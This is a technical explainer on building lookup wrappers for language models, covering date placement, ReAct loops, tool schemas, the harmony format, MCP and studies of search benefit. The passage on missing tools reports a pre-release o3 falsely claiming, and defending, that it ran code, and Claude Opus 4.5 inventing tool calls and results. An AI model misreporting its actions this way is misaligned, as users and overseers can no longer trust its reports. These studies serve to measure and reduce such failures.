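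A wrapper is unlikely to send a date in 1941. The dates that a broken clock typically produces, 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, did no more harm than a random date, and no date from 2024 to 2026 caused a statistically significant drop in any model's accuracy. Still, in the Llama results, two lines in the template made the model refuse questions it could answer.

### Today's date and the old map of Vietnam

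The date matters more when the answer depends on it. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, so millions of addresses now belong to a province with a different name. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models which province a given old ward belongs to. They counted a model as knowing about the reform if, when the question mentioned it, the model named the new province for at least half of the affected wards. At least 20 models met this threshold.

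The models often didn't use the new map even when they knew it. When asked the plain question, 14 of the 20 models gave the new province alone for at most 11% of the wards. Phan and Nguyen then put "as of" and a recent month in front of the question, without mentioning any reform. With that change, six models got every ward right. Claude Opus 4.8 did worst, giving the new province alone for only 14% of the wards because it usually named both provinces. The models may favor the old map because much more text describes it, but the study didn't examine training data.

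A developer would normally put the date in the system prompt, but it worked much worse there than in the question. Phan and Nguyen tested this on 80 wards without naming the old province, so that a model could not copy it from the question. With reasoning switched off and today's date in the system prompt, ten of twelve models still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of the wards. The "as of" prefix in the question did better for all eight models in the main comparison. It lowered the share of answers giving only the old province by 74 percentage points for GPT-6, but by only 8 for Tencent's HY4, which could be chance. With the prefix and reasoning switched on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

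Both the wording and the position of the date seem to matter. Putting "today is" and the date in the question helped six of the eight models, whereas putting "as of" and the date in the system prompt helped only three. Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt may indicate when the conversation takes place, while a date in the question limits what the question covers. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it directly.

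Providing the date through a tool worked no better. When the researchers offered a date tool but didn't tell the models to use it, five of six models never called it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29% of the questions and gave the old province every time. If the conversation already contained the date, as a tool result or in an earlier message, 69% to 99% of the answers were still purely old. All of these runs had reasoning off. When GPT-6-Luna had reasoning on and was explicitly told to call the tool, its share of purely old answers fell to 29%.

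Some models do respond to a date in the system prompt. Meta's Muse-Glimmer has a chat template that states both the cutoff and the current date. When Phan and Nguyen removed this block, the model gave only the new province for 9% of the wards, down from 55%. Presumably Meta trained the model with the block in place. Claude Fable 5.1's published system prompt has a slot for the date near the end. With the date there and reasoning enabled, the model named the new province first for 90% of the wards.

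One could reasonably object to the whole test because its questions name districts that no longer exist, which arguably makes the old province the correct literal answer. Phan and Nguyen therefore also asked about wards by their new names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 now gave the new province first for 85% to 93% of them, so the objection seems right for these two models. A DeepSeek model still gave the old province for 82% of the new ward names that had also existed before the reform, which is hard to explain as a literal reading.

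The researchers designed the experiments on position after seeing their first results, and ran most of them only once. Repeated runs of a related test varied by up to 10 points. But the researchers repeated the main comparison on 300 wards with six models, and all six did better with the date in the question.

A date in the question can also lower accuracy. For wards whose province had kept its name, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 began to answer with a neighbouring province, and their accuracy on those wards fell by 18 to 21 points. They apparently took the date as a sign that something had changed.

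A lookup template should therefore keep the date next to the question. In the Wikipedia template above, "Today is {today}" comes on the line before the user's question. A developer who splits that template into a system prompt and a user message should put the date line in the user message. For questions about current facts, the wrapper can also put "As of December 2026," in front of the question. A developer who does this should include some facts that haven't changed when testing the template.

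### Claimed cutoffs that are earlier than the real one

Researchers sometimes want a model to ignore part of what it knows, for example to test its forecasts on events that have already happened. They tell it to act as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date, which is a deliberately false statement of its limits. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provided three sets of questions for testing this method. One asks about facts that changed, another about words whose meaning changed, and the third about outcomes that depend on a later event the question doesn't mention. A question of the third kind might ask for a forecast of air travel in 2020 with a 2019 cutoff, and the answer should ignore the pandemic.

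Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tested GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b and Llama-3.3-70B on these questions. A plain instruction to respect the cutoff worked for 65% to 81% of the factual questions, depending on the model, but for only 39% to 62% of the questions that depended on an unmentioned event. The models had answered both sets correctly without the instruction, so they had the knowledge they were supposed to leave out.

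Asai and colleagues had the model write one sentence restating its cutoff before it answered. On the questions with an unmentioned event, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 64.6% and Llama's from 39.0% to 53.2%. The sentence contains no new information, but it puts the limit in the model's own output, right before the answer. The Vietnamese study also got better results with the relevant words close to the answer, though it changed the wording as well. Both studies therefore support putting the relevant words near the answer, but they don't prove that the improvements had the same cause.

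Adding "Let's think step by step" to the plain instruction instead lowered GPT-4o's success on these questions to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suspect that the model wrote down later events while working through the question and then used them. The phrase made almost no difference for gpt-oss-120b. Reasoning had helped models recall newer knowledge in the Vietnamese test, so it makes sense that it would hurt when they have to keep such knowledge out of their answers.

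The same study tested 900 historical events whose years Llama-3.3-70B had given correctly. It told the model that its cutoff was zero to nine years before the event, then asked whether an event of that name had ever occurred. With the plain instruction, the model gave the required "no" in 67% of cases when the cutoff fell in the year of the event, and in 75% when it fell nine years earlier. Having the model restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates raised the average over all ten distances from 72% to 90%. However, "no" was the right answer to every question with a cutoff, so a prompt that simply made the model say "no" more often would also have scored well. The test included no events from before the cutoff that could reveal this.

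A false date can change a model's answers even without any instruction to forget. Phan and Nguyen told models in the system prompt that it was 1 January 2025. In one version of their test, Claude Opus 5.5 gave only the old province for 6% of the wards without the false date and for at least 80% with it. Most of the other models already answered from the old map, so they had little room to change.

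A stated cutoff therefore affects what information from training a model uses, but later information can still appear in the answer, so a developer can't rely on the statement to keep it out. The results also suggest that if a developer upgrades the model but forgets to update the cutoff in the wrapper, the new model may leave out newer information from its training.

### Tools that the prompt mentions but the wrapper does not provide

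In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code in tests where it could not run any. When challenged, it defended these claims, in one case by saying that it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT.

Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani (2026), in *AgentAM*, measured something similar in an assistant for engineers who print metal parts with a laser. Claude Opus 4.5 answered the engineers' questions by calling a program that predicts the results of a given laser power and speed. The system prompt included instructions to use the tools for every quantitative answer and "never estimate model outputs yourself". With the tools connected, the model called the prediction tool 324 times in 325 runs with simple requests for a prediction.

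The researchers then removed all the tools but kept the system prompt, and ran 145 questions five times each. The model did not say in any of the 725 runs that it lacked access to the tools. It wrote an invented tool call as ordinary text in 80.4% of runs. Most of these answers ended after the call, but 17.5% of all runs also contained an invented result, such as a "spatter index" with a confidence interval.

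An invented call alone is less serious than an invented result. In a template like the Wikipedia one, the model should write its calls as text. Here the prompt required tools that the interface did not offer, and the model made up calls to fit the prompt. It invented no calls in the runs on general concepts or on other metals. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani also think their prompt probably encouraged the imitation, so they tried two other prompts.

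The neutral prompt only described the assistant's role. The disclosure prompt also instructed the model to say so if a predictive program or tool was not available, and not to invent outputs. The table covers the 505 runs that asked for a prediction or a recommended setting, all without tools.

| What the answer contained | Original prompt | Neutral prompt | Disclosure prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented tool call | 92.3% | 0% | 0% |
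| Values presented as the output of a program or database | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| A prediction or verdict, with no mention that the program was missing | 2.4% | 85.6% | 15.6% |
| A statement that the program was missing, then estimates | 0% | 0% | 69.5% |
| Only a statement that the program was missing | 0% | 0% | 10.1% |
| None of these | 4.2% | 9.7% | 4.8% |

With the neutral prompt, the model stopped inventing calls but made predictions from memory instead. This is a milder failure than inventing a tool's output, because most of the predictions were hedged and the prompt gave no indication that a program should have been available. An engineer who used the numbers would still have had no support for them.

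With the disclosure prompt, about 80% of answers mentioned that the program was missing, compared with none before. Most of these answers still gave estimates, so the prompt changed what the model did much less than how it presented its answers. A clearly labeled rough estimate may be fine for planning an experiment, but not for a child's dose of medicine.

The disclosure prompt was also conditional. It told the model what to do if a tool was missing, but the model had to infer from an empty tool list that one was missing. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani did not test a direct statement such as "No prediction program is connected in this conversation". Developers would most want to see that comparison, because a wrapper could easily add the sentence. The study also covers only one model.

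Another part of the same study shows that supplying a missing fact can stop a model from inventing it. When an engineer asked about a laser power outside the program's supported range, the tool moved the value to the nearest limit and reported this, but did not give the full range. In 8 of 50 runs the model made up the rest of the range, for instance stating 160–240 watts when the real range was 160–430. After the researchers changed the tool to return the range and ran the questions again, all 50 answers stated it correctly.

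## Running the loop from the model's request to Wikipedia and back

The loop itself takes about a dozen lines of code. Yao (2023), in *ReAct Prompting*, published the program that ran ReAct on GPT-3. For a single question it does roughly this:

```
prompt = instructions + solved examples + question

for i = 1 to 7:
    text = model(prompt + "Thought i:", stop = "Observation i:")
    split text into a thought and an action
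    if the action is Finish[answer]:
        return answer
    result = run the action
    snippet = the first few sentences of the result
    prompt = prompt + thought + action + "Observation i:" + snippet

return an empty answer
```

The first line fills the template, and each round adds a thought, an action and an observation, which is ReAct's name for a tool result. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer. If there is none after seven rounds, the program stops and submits an empty answer.

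Splitting the text is the fragile part, because the model may not keep to the format. Yao's program looks for a line that begins with "Action 1:". If there is none, it keeps the first line of the output as the thought, adds "Action 1:" to the prompt itself and calls the model again, with the output set to stop at the end of the line. Because the prompt now ends with that label, the model is likely to write an action.

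In March 2023, Willison built a similar loop for a chat model in *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs*. His program also searches the output for an action line, but if it finds none, it treats the output as the final answer. This is simpler, but a model that writes "Actions:" by mistake ends the loop before the lookup happens.

### How a stop sequence works

A stop sequence is a string set on the server that runs the model, and it isn't part of the model's input. After each new token, the server checks whether the generated text contains the string. If it does, the server stops generating and returns the text before the string. The wrapper then adds the label back, followed by the real result.

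Goodside's stop sequence, "Out[", has no number, so he could use it throughout an IPython session. But IPython also lets a command refer to an earlier result, such as Out[2]. If GPT-3 had written Out[2] * 3, the server would have cut the command off at "Out[".

Yao's stop sequence starts with a line break and includes the number of the round. The model can therefore write "Observation 1:" in the middle of a line without ending the generation. But if it writes the wrong number, such as "Observation 2:" in the first round, the string doesn't match and the model goes on to invent a result. LangChain's copy of the ReAct examples has no numbers in the labels, so one stop string can work for every round. Yao's program also limits each call to 100 tokens, which keeps any invented result short.

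Willison's program has no stop sequence. Its system prompt tells the model to write PAUSE after an action, and a chat model usually stops there because it has learned to end its messages.

### Three actions and any number of thoughts

Yao and colleagues gave the model three actions for answering questions with Wikipedia:

- search[entity] returns the first five sentences of the article with that title. If no such article exists, it returns the titles of the five most similar ones from Wikipedia's search engine.
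- lookup[string] returns the next sentence in the article that contains the string, like the Ctrl+F function in a browser.
- finish[answer] ends the task with that answer.

These tools are much weaker than the search systems of the time, because they mostly need the exact title and return only a small part of the article. Yao and colleagues chose them to imitate how a person uses Wikipedia and to make the model reason about what to look up.

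The definitions leave some decisions to the program. Yao's code treats a full stop followed by a space as the end of a sentence. Lookup ignores capitalization, and repeating the same lookup moves on to the next match, so the program has to store which article is open and how many matches it has already returned. After a failed search the old article stays open, so the next lookup returns a sentence from that article, which the model may no longer treat as open. The prompt's instructions are also slightly wrong, because they describe the result as the first paragraph of an article, but the code returns five sentences.

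ReAct's formal definition adds thoughts to this list. If A is the set of actions and L is the set of all possible texts, the model chooses from the larger set Â = A ∪ L. The members of L are thoughts, which change only the context.

Yao and colleagues note that learning to act in the larger set requires strong prior knowledge of language, because L is unlimited. They therefore used a large trained model and showed it a few examples of useful thoughts, such as a plan, a fact extracted from an observation or an idea for a different search.

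In the question-answering prompts, every action follows a thought, and one call to the model produces both. In the published code for a text game set in a household, a thought takes up a turn of its own. The format requires a reply to every turn, so the program always replies to a thought with "OK.", which contains no information about the game.

### From *Metropolis* to Vienna in five calls

Suppose the question is in which country the director of the 1927 film *Metropolis* was born. The observations below quote the Wikipedia articles, with [...] in place of longer passages. The model's lines are made up. A model of 2026 would probably remember that Fritz Lang directed the film and start with him, but the example takes a longer route to show more of what can happen.

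The prompt for the first call ends like this:

```
[instructions and six solved examples]
Question: In which country was the director of the 1927 film
Metropolis born?
Thought 1:
```

The model writes that it needs to find the film, then its director, then the director's birthplace, and requests Search[Metropolis]. An article with exactly this title exists, but it is about large cities. Yao's program can recognise a page that lists several meanings, because such pages usually contain the words "may refer to:". The article on cities isn't one of them, so the program returns its opening sentences without any warning. The prompt for the second call is now:

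```
[instructions, examples and question]
Thought 1: I need to search Metropolis, find its director, then
find where the director was born.
Action 1: Search[Metropolis]
Observation 1: A metropolis is a large city or conurbation [...]
Thought 2:
```

The model has to notice that this is the wrong subject. One of the solved examples prepares it for the situation. In that example a search for "High Plains" returns a line about two different regions, and the next search is for "High Plains (United States)". The model does the same here, and the prompt for the third call contains the reworded search:

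```
[everything in the second prompt up to "Thought 2:"]
 This is about cities. I should search for the film.
Action 2: Search[Metropolis (1927 film)]
Observation 2: Metropolis is a 1927 German expressionist
science-fiction silent film directed by Fritz Lang [...]
Thought 3:
```

Now the model has a name to search for. The prompt for the fourth call adds the beginning of the article on Lang:

```
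[everything in the third prompt up to "Thought 3:"]
 The director is Fritz Lang. I need to find where he was born.
Action 3: Search[Fritz Lang]
Observation 3: Friedrich Christian Anton Lang ([...] December 5,
1890 – August 2, 1976) [...] was an Austrian film director [...]
and its sequel The Testament of Dr.
Thought 4:
```

The observation breaks off in the middle of a film title because the code treats the full stop in "Dr." as the end of a sentence. The same rule requires a space after the full stop, but Wikipedia puts its footnote marks there, so the code counts the article's first three sentences as one.

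The model could answer "Austria" at this point, since the article calls Lang an Austrian director. But nationality and birthplace are different things, and a careful model would look for the birthplace. The prompt for the fifth call shows what it finds:

```
[everything in the fourth prompt up to "Thought 4:"]
 This gives his nationality but not his birthplace.
Action 4: Lookup[born]
Observation 4: Lang was born in Vienna, as the second son of
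Anton Lang [...]
Thought 5:
```

Vienna is now the capital of Austria, but it was part of Austria-Hungary when Lang was born there in 1890. The date comes from the third observation and the city from the fourth. Neither observation includes the country's name, so the model must recall it or make another call to look it up. It writes that Vienna was then in Austria-Hungary and ends with Finish[Austria-Hungary].

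The best answer depends on who is asking. "Austria-Hungary" is correct for Lang's date of birth, but a person planning a trip to his birthplace would want "Austria". For a human reader, the wrapper should let the model give both, as in "Vienna, then in Austria-Hungary and now in Austria". Yao's program grades answers by exact match, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles such as "the". If the answer key contained only "Austria", the program would mark both "Austria-Hungary" and the fuller answer wrong.

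### Choosing what the model gets to read

The Wikipedia article on Lang does name the state, in a box beside the opening paragraphs that gives his birthplace as "Vienna, Austria-Hungary (now Austria)". Yao's program collects only paragraphs and lists, so it misses this line, which would have made the fourth step unnecessary. People often ask an encyclopedia about dates, places and numbers, which Wikipedia puts in such boxes, so a wrapper for factual questions should include the boxes.

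The number of titles returned also matters. In another of the solved examples, a search for Adam Clayton Powell finds no single article and returns seven similar titles. The article the model needs, about a documentary film, is sixth. The published program keeps only five titles, so it would have removed that one.

Snippets can also be too short to understand. If the model repeated Lookup[born] in the article on Lang, it would get a sentence saying that Anton Lang's father was unknown and his mother was a maid from Moravia. The sentence doesn't mention that Anton was the director's father, and the director's own full name includes "Anton", so a model could easily mistake Anton's parents for Fritz Lang's. The previous sentence in the article would have prevented the confusion. LangChain's version of ReAct, now deprecated, returned the whole paragraph that contained the string.

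Short extracts are often enough, though. Willison's Wikipedia tool returns the snippet of the first search result. For a question about which countries border England, the snippet named Wales and Scotland, then broke off partway through a sentence about the Irish Sea. The model still answered correctly. The snippet also contained the code that highlights the search term, which a wrapper should remove because it wastes tokens.

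DSPy is a library for building language-model programs. The search tool in its *Tutorial* returns the text of the five best matches and the titles of up to 25 more, and a second tool opens an article by its title. A search for "Metropolis" can show several candidates at once, so the model doesn't have to guess which titles Wikipedia uses for the film and the city.

The wrapper could also return the whole article. This avoids most of the problems with cutting, but the text stays in the prompt for the rest of the loop. An article of x tokens that arrives after call k adds x(n − k) input tokens to a run of n calls. A 10,000-token article that arrives after the third call therefore adds 20,000 tokens to a run of five calls and 170,000 to a run of twenty.

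Goodside's idea is to have a second model call read the article and return only an answer. That call reads the 10,000 tokens once, which saves tokens if the main loop would otherwise have read the article at least twice. However, the main model can no longer check the source. If the second call returns "Vienna, Austria", the main model doesn't receive the mention of Austria-Hungary in the article's infobox. Asking for a short quotation along with the answer would help.

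Error messages are observations too, so their wording affects what the model does next. A "Could not find" message followed by similar titles gives the model something to try. Yao's program is less helpful when a lookup fails, because it returns "No more results." whether the string never occurs in the article or the model has already read every match. LangChain's version separates the two cases as "No Results" and "No More Results". If the model requests a tool that doesn't exist, Willison's program stops with an error, while Yao's returns "Invalid action:" and the text of the request. Listing the three valid actions there would add perhaps thirty tokens and would probably save a call.

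The developer also has to set a maximum number of steps. Yao and colleagues allowed seven for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require two or more Wikipedia passages, and five for FEVER, a set of claims to check. More steps didn't improve the results. Among the runs that ended with a correct answer, only 0.84% on HotpotQA and 1.33% on FEVER used all the allowed steps. Seven steps would be too few for today's longer research tasks, but the developer can still measure how many steps successful runs take and set the limit a little above that.

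### The cost of reading the prompt again

Like a wrapper, this loop sends nP + s·n(n − 1)/2 tokens in n calls, where P is the length of the prefix (the instructions, examples and question) and s is the length of one step. The table gives the totals for a prefix of 1,500 tokens and steps of 400.

| Model calls | Length of the last prompt | Tokens read in total | Tokens already read in an earlier call |
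|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,100 | 11,500 | 8,400 |
| 20 | 9,100 | 106,000 | 96,900 |

Going from five calls to twenty multiplies the total number of tokens by about nine. The repeated prefix accounts for most of the total at five calls, but the growing history makes up most of it at twenty.

Prompt caching reduces the cost of the tokens in the last column. Over the twenty calls, the server fully processes 9,100 tokens instead of 106,000. Providers usually still charge for cached tokens, but at a lower price. If a cached token cost a tenth as much as an ordinary one, the twenty calls would cost as much as 18,790 ordinary tokens. The total cost still grows with the square of the number of calls, but more slowly.

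The cache works only for the part of the prompt before the first change. After the second search, a wrapper could delete the useless observation about cities to shorten every later prompt, but the text after the deletion would change position, and the server would have to process it again. Deleting one short snippet isn't worth the extra processing. It makes more sense to delete a long article that the model no longer needs, or many old results at once.

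### Schemas and messages in native tool calling

In native tool calling, a machine-readable schema for each tool replaces ReAct's solved examples. OpenRouter's *Tool Calling* gives one for a weather tool in OpenAI's format. A schema for ReAct's search action could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "search_wikipedia",
  "description": "Returns the opening sentences of an article,
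                  or similar titles if there is no such article.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "title": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Exact title, e.g. Metropolis (1927 film)"
      }
    },
    "required": ["title"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The schema's descriptions serve the same purpose as the prompt's instructions. Its example is a title with a bracketed addition, which may lead the model to request the right article on the first attempt.

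According to *payload walkthrough*, a page from a programming workshop, the API guarantees that the arguments match the schema when the strict setting is on. The wrapper then no longer needs the repair call from Yao's program. The guarantee covers only the form of the request, so a search for "Metropolis", which is a valid string, would still return the article on cities.

The model receives a schema as text. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the server inserts the definitions into the system message, in a syntax the model saw in training, and that OpenAI bills for them as input. The definitions are part of the fixed prefix P, so twenty tools with long descriptions make every call more expensive. OpenAI recommended using fewer functions or shorter descriptions if this became a problem.

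The sequence of calls in the current version of OpenAI's *Function calling* is still the one from ReAct. OpenAI's harmony format, which the company designed for its open gpt-oss models, shows what the exchange looks like from the model's side. OpenAI warns that these models don't work correctly without it. Every message has a header with a role, such as user or tool, and the model's own messages also name one of three channels. Reasoning goes in the analysis channel, tool calls in the commentary channel and the reply to the user in the final channel. The format covers the same parts as a ReAct prompt:

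| Part of the loop | ReAct prompt | Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Text after "Thought 3:" | Message in the analysis channel |
| Tool call | Search[Fritz Lang] | Message in the commentary channel, addressed to functions.search_wikipedia |
| End of the call | Stop sequence "Observation 3:" | Special token that marks the end of a call |
| Tool result | Text after "Observation 3:" | Message with the role of tool, addressed to the assistant |
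| Answer | Finish[Austria-Hungary] | Message in the final channel |

The special token is safer than a string such as "Out[" because neither an article nor a line of code can contain it by accident, as long as the wrapper encodes Wikipedia's sentences as plain text. The commentary channel can also hold a short message for the user, such as an announcement that the model is about to look up two people. The Hugging Face discussion *Errors in chat template compared to spec* quotes OpenAI's guide on this point. ReAct had no place for such a message because everything outside Finish was internal.

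Separate roles give the model a way to tell a tool's text from the user's. Willison's program returned the observation in the user's role, so text from Wikipedia reached the model in the same way as the user's request. Harmony also ranks the roles for cases where instructions conflict. *ChatML vs Harmony* lists them from most to least authority as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Wikipedia's text, returned in the tool role, should therefore have the least authority, though this depends on how well the model has learned the ranking.

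A program still has to parse the output. vllm-mlx's *harmony tool parser*, part of the software that runs these models on a server, searches the generated text for the markers of each channel, much as Yao's program searched for "Action 1:". This parsing can fail too. In *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a post on LangChain's forum, a developer describes an agent that handled a couple of tool calls correctly. When a question needed about five or more, the agent sometimes returned a raw tool call as its final answer, and the loop ended early. This is one report, and the developer hadn't found the cause, but the failure resembles a missed action line in Willison's 2023 program.

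### The Model Context Protocol and the open article

Harmony covers the text that passes between the wrapper and the model. The wrapper also has to reach the tool, which may run on another company's server. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this in 2024. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the alternative, in which a model without tools suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out by hand, roughly as Goodside did with his Python window.

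The latest revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) dates from 28 July. To run a tool, the wrapper sends a request called tools/call. For the third step of the example, the main part of it would be:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_wikipedia",
    "arguments": {"title": "Fritz Lang"}
  }
}
```

The server's response has the same number, so the wrapper can match it to the request:

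```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {"type": "text", "text": "Friedrich Christian Anton Lang [...]"}
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The wrapper extracts the text from the response and passes it to the model in the format that model uses. The same Wikipedia server can therefore work with a gpt-oss model, a Claude model or a ReAct prompt. A server can also respond that it needs more input to complete the call. A Wikipedia server could use this to have the user specify which *Metropolis* they mean instead of returning the article on cities.

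The isError field matters because MCP has two kinds of error. A protocol error means the request itself is wrong, and the wrapper may handle it without involving the model. A tool execution error comes back as a result with isError set to true, and the wrapper can add its text to the prompt. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, an MCP proposal that is now part of the standard, moved invalid arguments from the first kind to the second. It reports that in the code editor Cursor, before this change, the model typically filled in the year 2024 when a user gave only a day and a month, and the server rejected the date. The model never received the reason, so it sent the same request three times.

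Strict schemas can prevent some of these errors, but a date in the wrong year can still pass because it is a valid date. The July revision allows more detailed schemas. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, developers previously had to leave many conditional rules to the tool's description or to their own checks. They can now write such rules into the schema, for example requiring that a request with a string to look up also name an article.

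That rule would help with ReAct's lookup action, which doesn't fit the new protocol as it stands. Lookup[born] contains no title, because Yao's program keeps track of which article is open. The July revision of MCP removed sessions, so each request now has to carry the information the server needs. A server that keeps something between calls has to give the model a handle, a short identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. A lookup tool for MCP would therefore take the string to find, either the article's title or a handle, and perhaps the number of the match. The request becomes longer, but an unnoticed failure in an earlier search can no longer make the model search the wrong article.

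## Measuring how much lookup improves answers

Lookup helps when the model doesn't know the answer, finds the right text and uses it correctly, so the benefit varies with the model and the questions. When PaLM-540B searched Wikipedia in 2022, it did a little better on one test and a little worse on another. In a 2026 comparison, search greatly improved the answers of several open models, but for the strongest model the losses nearly cancelled the gains.

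### ReAct with PaLM-540B

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on HotpotQA and FEVER. On FEVER, the model has to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information to do either. They compared ReAct with chain of thought, in which the model reasons in writing but can't search. In a stronger version of chain of thought, the model reasoned through each question 21 times with some randomness, and the program took the most common answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

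| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning alone | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Majority vote of 21 reasoned answers | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Search without written thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, falling back on the majority vote | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote, falling back on ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| Best system trained for the test | 67.5 | 89.5 |

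On HotpotQA, ReAct did worse than reasoning alone and slightly worse than answering directly. On FEVER, it beat reasoning alone by 4.6 points. Yao and colleagues think it did better on FEVER because true and false claims may differ only in a small detail, so checking the text helps.

Yao later ran ReAct on GPT-3 with 500 random questions per test. At that sample size, a score near 30% has a standard error of about two points, so gaps of one or two points mean little. GPT-3 scored 30.4 on HotpotQA, about as well as PaLM, and 54 on FEVER, clearly worse than PaLM.

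The best results came from two rules for combining search with memory. Under one rule, the program starts with ReAct and switches to the majority vote if ReAct reaches its step limit without an answer. This raised the HotpotQA score from 27.4 to 35.1. The switch affects only questions that ReAct left unanswered, so ReAct must have left at least 7.7% of the questions unanswered.

The other rule starts with the majority vote and switches to ReAct if the most common answer gets less than half the votes (ten or fewer with 21 samples). Disagreement between the samples suggests that the model doesn't know the answer, so the rule is an early method for deciding when to search.

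The combinations gain less over the majority vote than over a single attempt at reasoning. The best combination beats the vote by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 4.2 on FEVER. The combinations also use less computation, matching the 21-sample vote with only three to five samples.

### Fewer inventions, but no more right answers

To find out why ReAct did no better on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues read 200 runs, 50 with right answers and 50 with wrong ones for each method. They sorted the wrong answers by cause:

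| Cause of the wrong answer | Reasoning alone | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or reasoning | 56% | 0% |
| Faulty reasoning | 16% | 47% |
| Search returned nothing useful | – | 23% |
| Right answer that didn't match the key exactly | 28% | 29% |

These are shares of the wrong answers, so they must be multiplied by each method's error rate. Reasoning alone failed on 70.6% of the questions, so made-up facts caused about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions. ReAct avoided those errors, but per 100 questions it made about 23 more reasoning errors and gave another 17 wrong answers because of useless searches. These new errors cancelled the whole improvement. The figures are rough because they come from only 50 wrong answers per method, but they fit the overall scores well.

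Yao and colleagues blame the extra reasoning errors on ReAct's fixed order of thought, action and observation, which leaves the model less freedom in how it reasons. Reasoning errors also include runs in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. After a useless search, the model often had trouble finding a new approach.

Made-up content appeared in 14% of the right answers from reasoning alone, but in only 6% of ReAct's. Reasoning alone scores about 25.3% and ReAct about 25.8% if only right answers without made-up content count. If the two methods were equally accurate, a user who wants to check an answer would have good reason to prefer ReAct.

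More than a quarter of the answers marked wrong in both groups were right but didn't match the answer key exactly. Some of the HotpotQA keys were also out of date, which is particularly unfair to a method that looks up the current answer.

Training removed much of ReAct's disadvantage. After training on successful ReAct runs, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM did better than the 62-billion-parameter version did with any of the prompts. Training the models to answer directly or to reason without searching helped much less. Yao and colleagues suggest that these other kinds of training mostly teach a model to memorise facts, while training on ReAct runs teaches it how to find them.

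### How much ReAct depended on its examples

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, argued that ReAct's success came mainly from worked examples that closely resembled the test tasks. They used ALFWorld, the household text game from the ReAct paper. It has six kinds of task, such as putting an object somewhere or heating it, and ReAct's prompt always contained two solved examples of the kind being tested.

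They changed the examples and measured how many tasks the model completed. The table gives the percentages from the later journal version, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*

| Model | Original ReAct prompt | Thoughts replaced by irrelevant text | No thoughts | Both examples from another kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 30 | 34.3 | 1.6 |
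| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 50.7 | 41 | 44 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 26.7 | 36.6 | 70.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 30 | 43.3 | 6.6 |

The last column is strong evidence that the examples mattered. Missing commands may explain part of the collapse, because the examples also show which commands the game accepts, and an example of putting a bottle on a shelf doesn't show how to heat food. But missing commands can't explain all of it. Examples of heating food include putting it in a microwave, yet with these examples GPT-3.5 Instruct completed none of the tasks that only required putting an object somewhere.

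The evidence about thoughts is mixed. GPT-4 did far better without them, while Claude 3 Opus did worse without them and much worse when irrelevant text replaced them. The Claude results don't fit Bhambri and colleagues' conclusion that the content of the thoughts has little influence on success. The researchers ran GPT-4 and Claude on only 60 tasks each, so the smaller differences in those rows could be due to chance.

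Yao and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. In their paper, the worst of six ReAct prompts completed 48% of the tasks, and the best prompt without thoughts completed 45%. But all six ReAct prompts used examples of the same kind as the test task, so this comparison doesn't address the criticism.

Neither version of the critique tested the Wikipedia tasks, HotpotQA and FEVER. The examples for both came from each test's own training questions, so the same doubt applies, but nobody has measured how much the examples mattered. A developer who still uses worked examples should include one for each kind of question. When Bhambri and colleagues gave one example of each of the six tasks, most models did about as well as with the original prompt.

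### Searching never, always or by choice

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran every question with and without a search tool, because an average score can't show whether a particular search was worth making. They tested six open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026.

In the main task, the model wrote a paragraph about each of 500 names and terms from real ChatGPT conversations. About half of the 500 have no Wikipedia page. The search tool returned up to five results, each with a title, a snippet and a web address. GPT-4o then split each paragraph into claims and checked them on the web. The score was the share of correct claims.

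Let s₀(x) be the score for question x without the tool and s₁(x) the score when the model has to use it. Wu and colleagues define two quantities:

- The model needs the tool if s₀(x) is below an acceptable level, which is 0.9 in this task.
- The utility of the tool is Δ(x) = s₁(x) − s₀(x), which is negative if the tool makes the answer worse.

Need depends only on the model and the question, while utility also depends on what the search returns and how well the model uses it. No score can exceed 1, so utility is at most 1 − s₀(x), and search cannot improve an answer that already scores 1.

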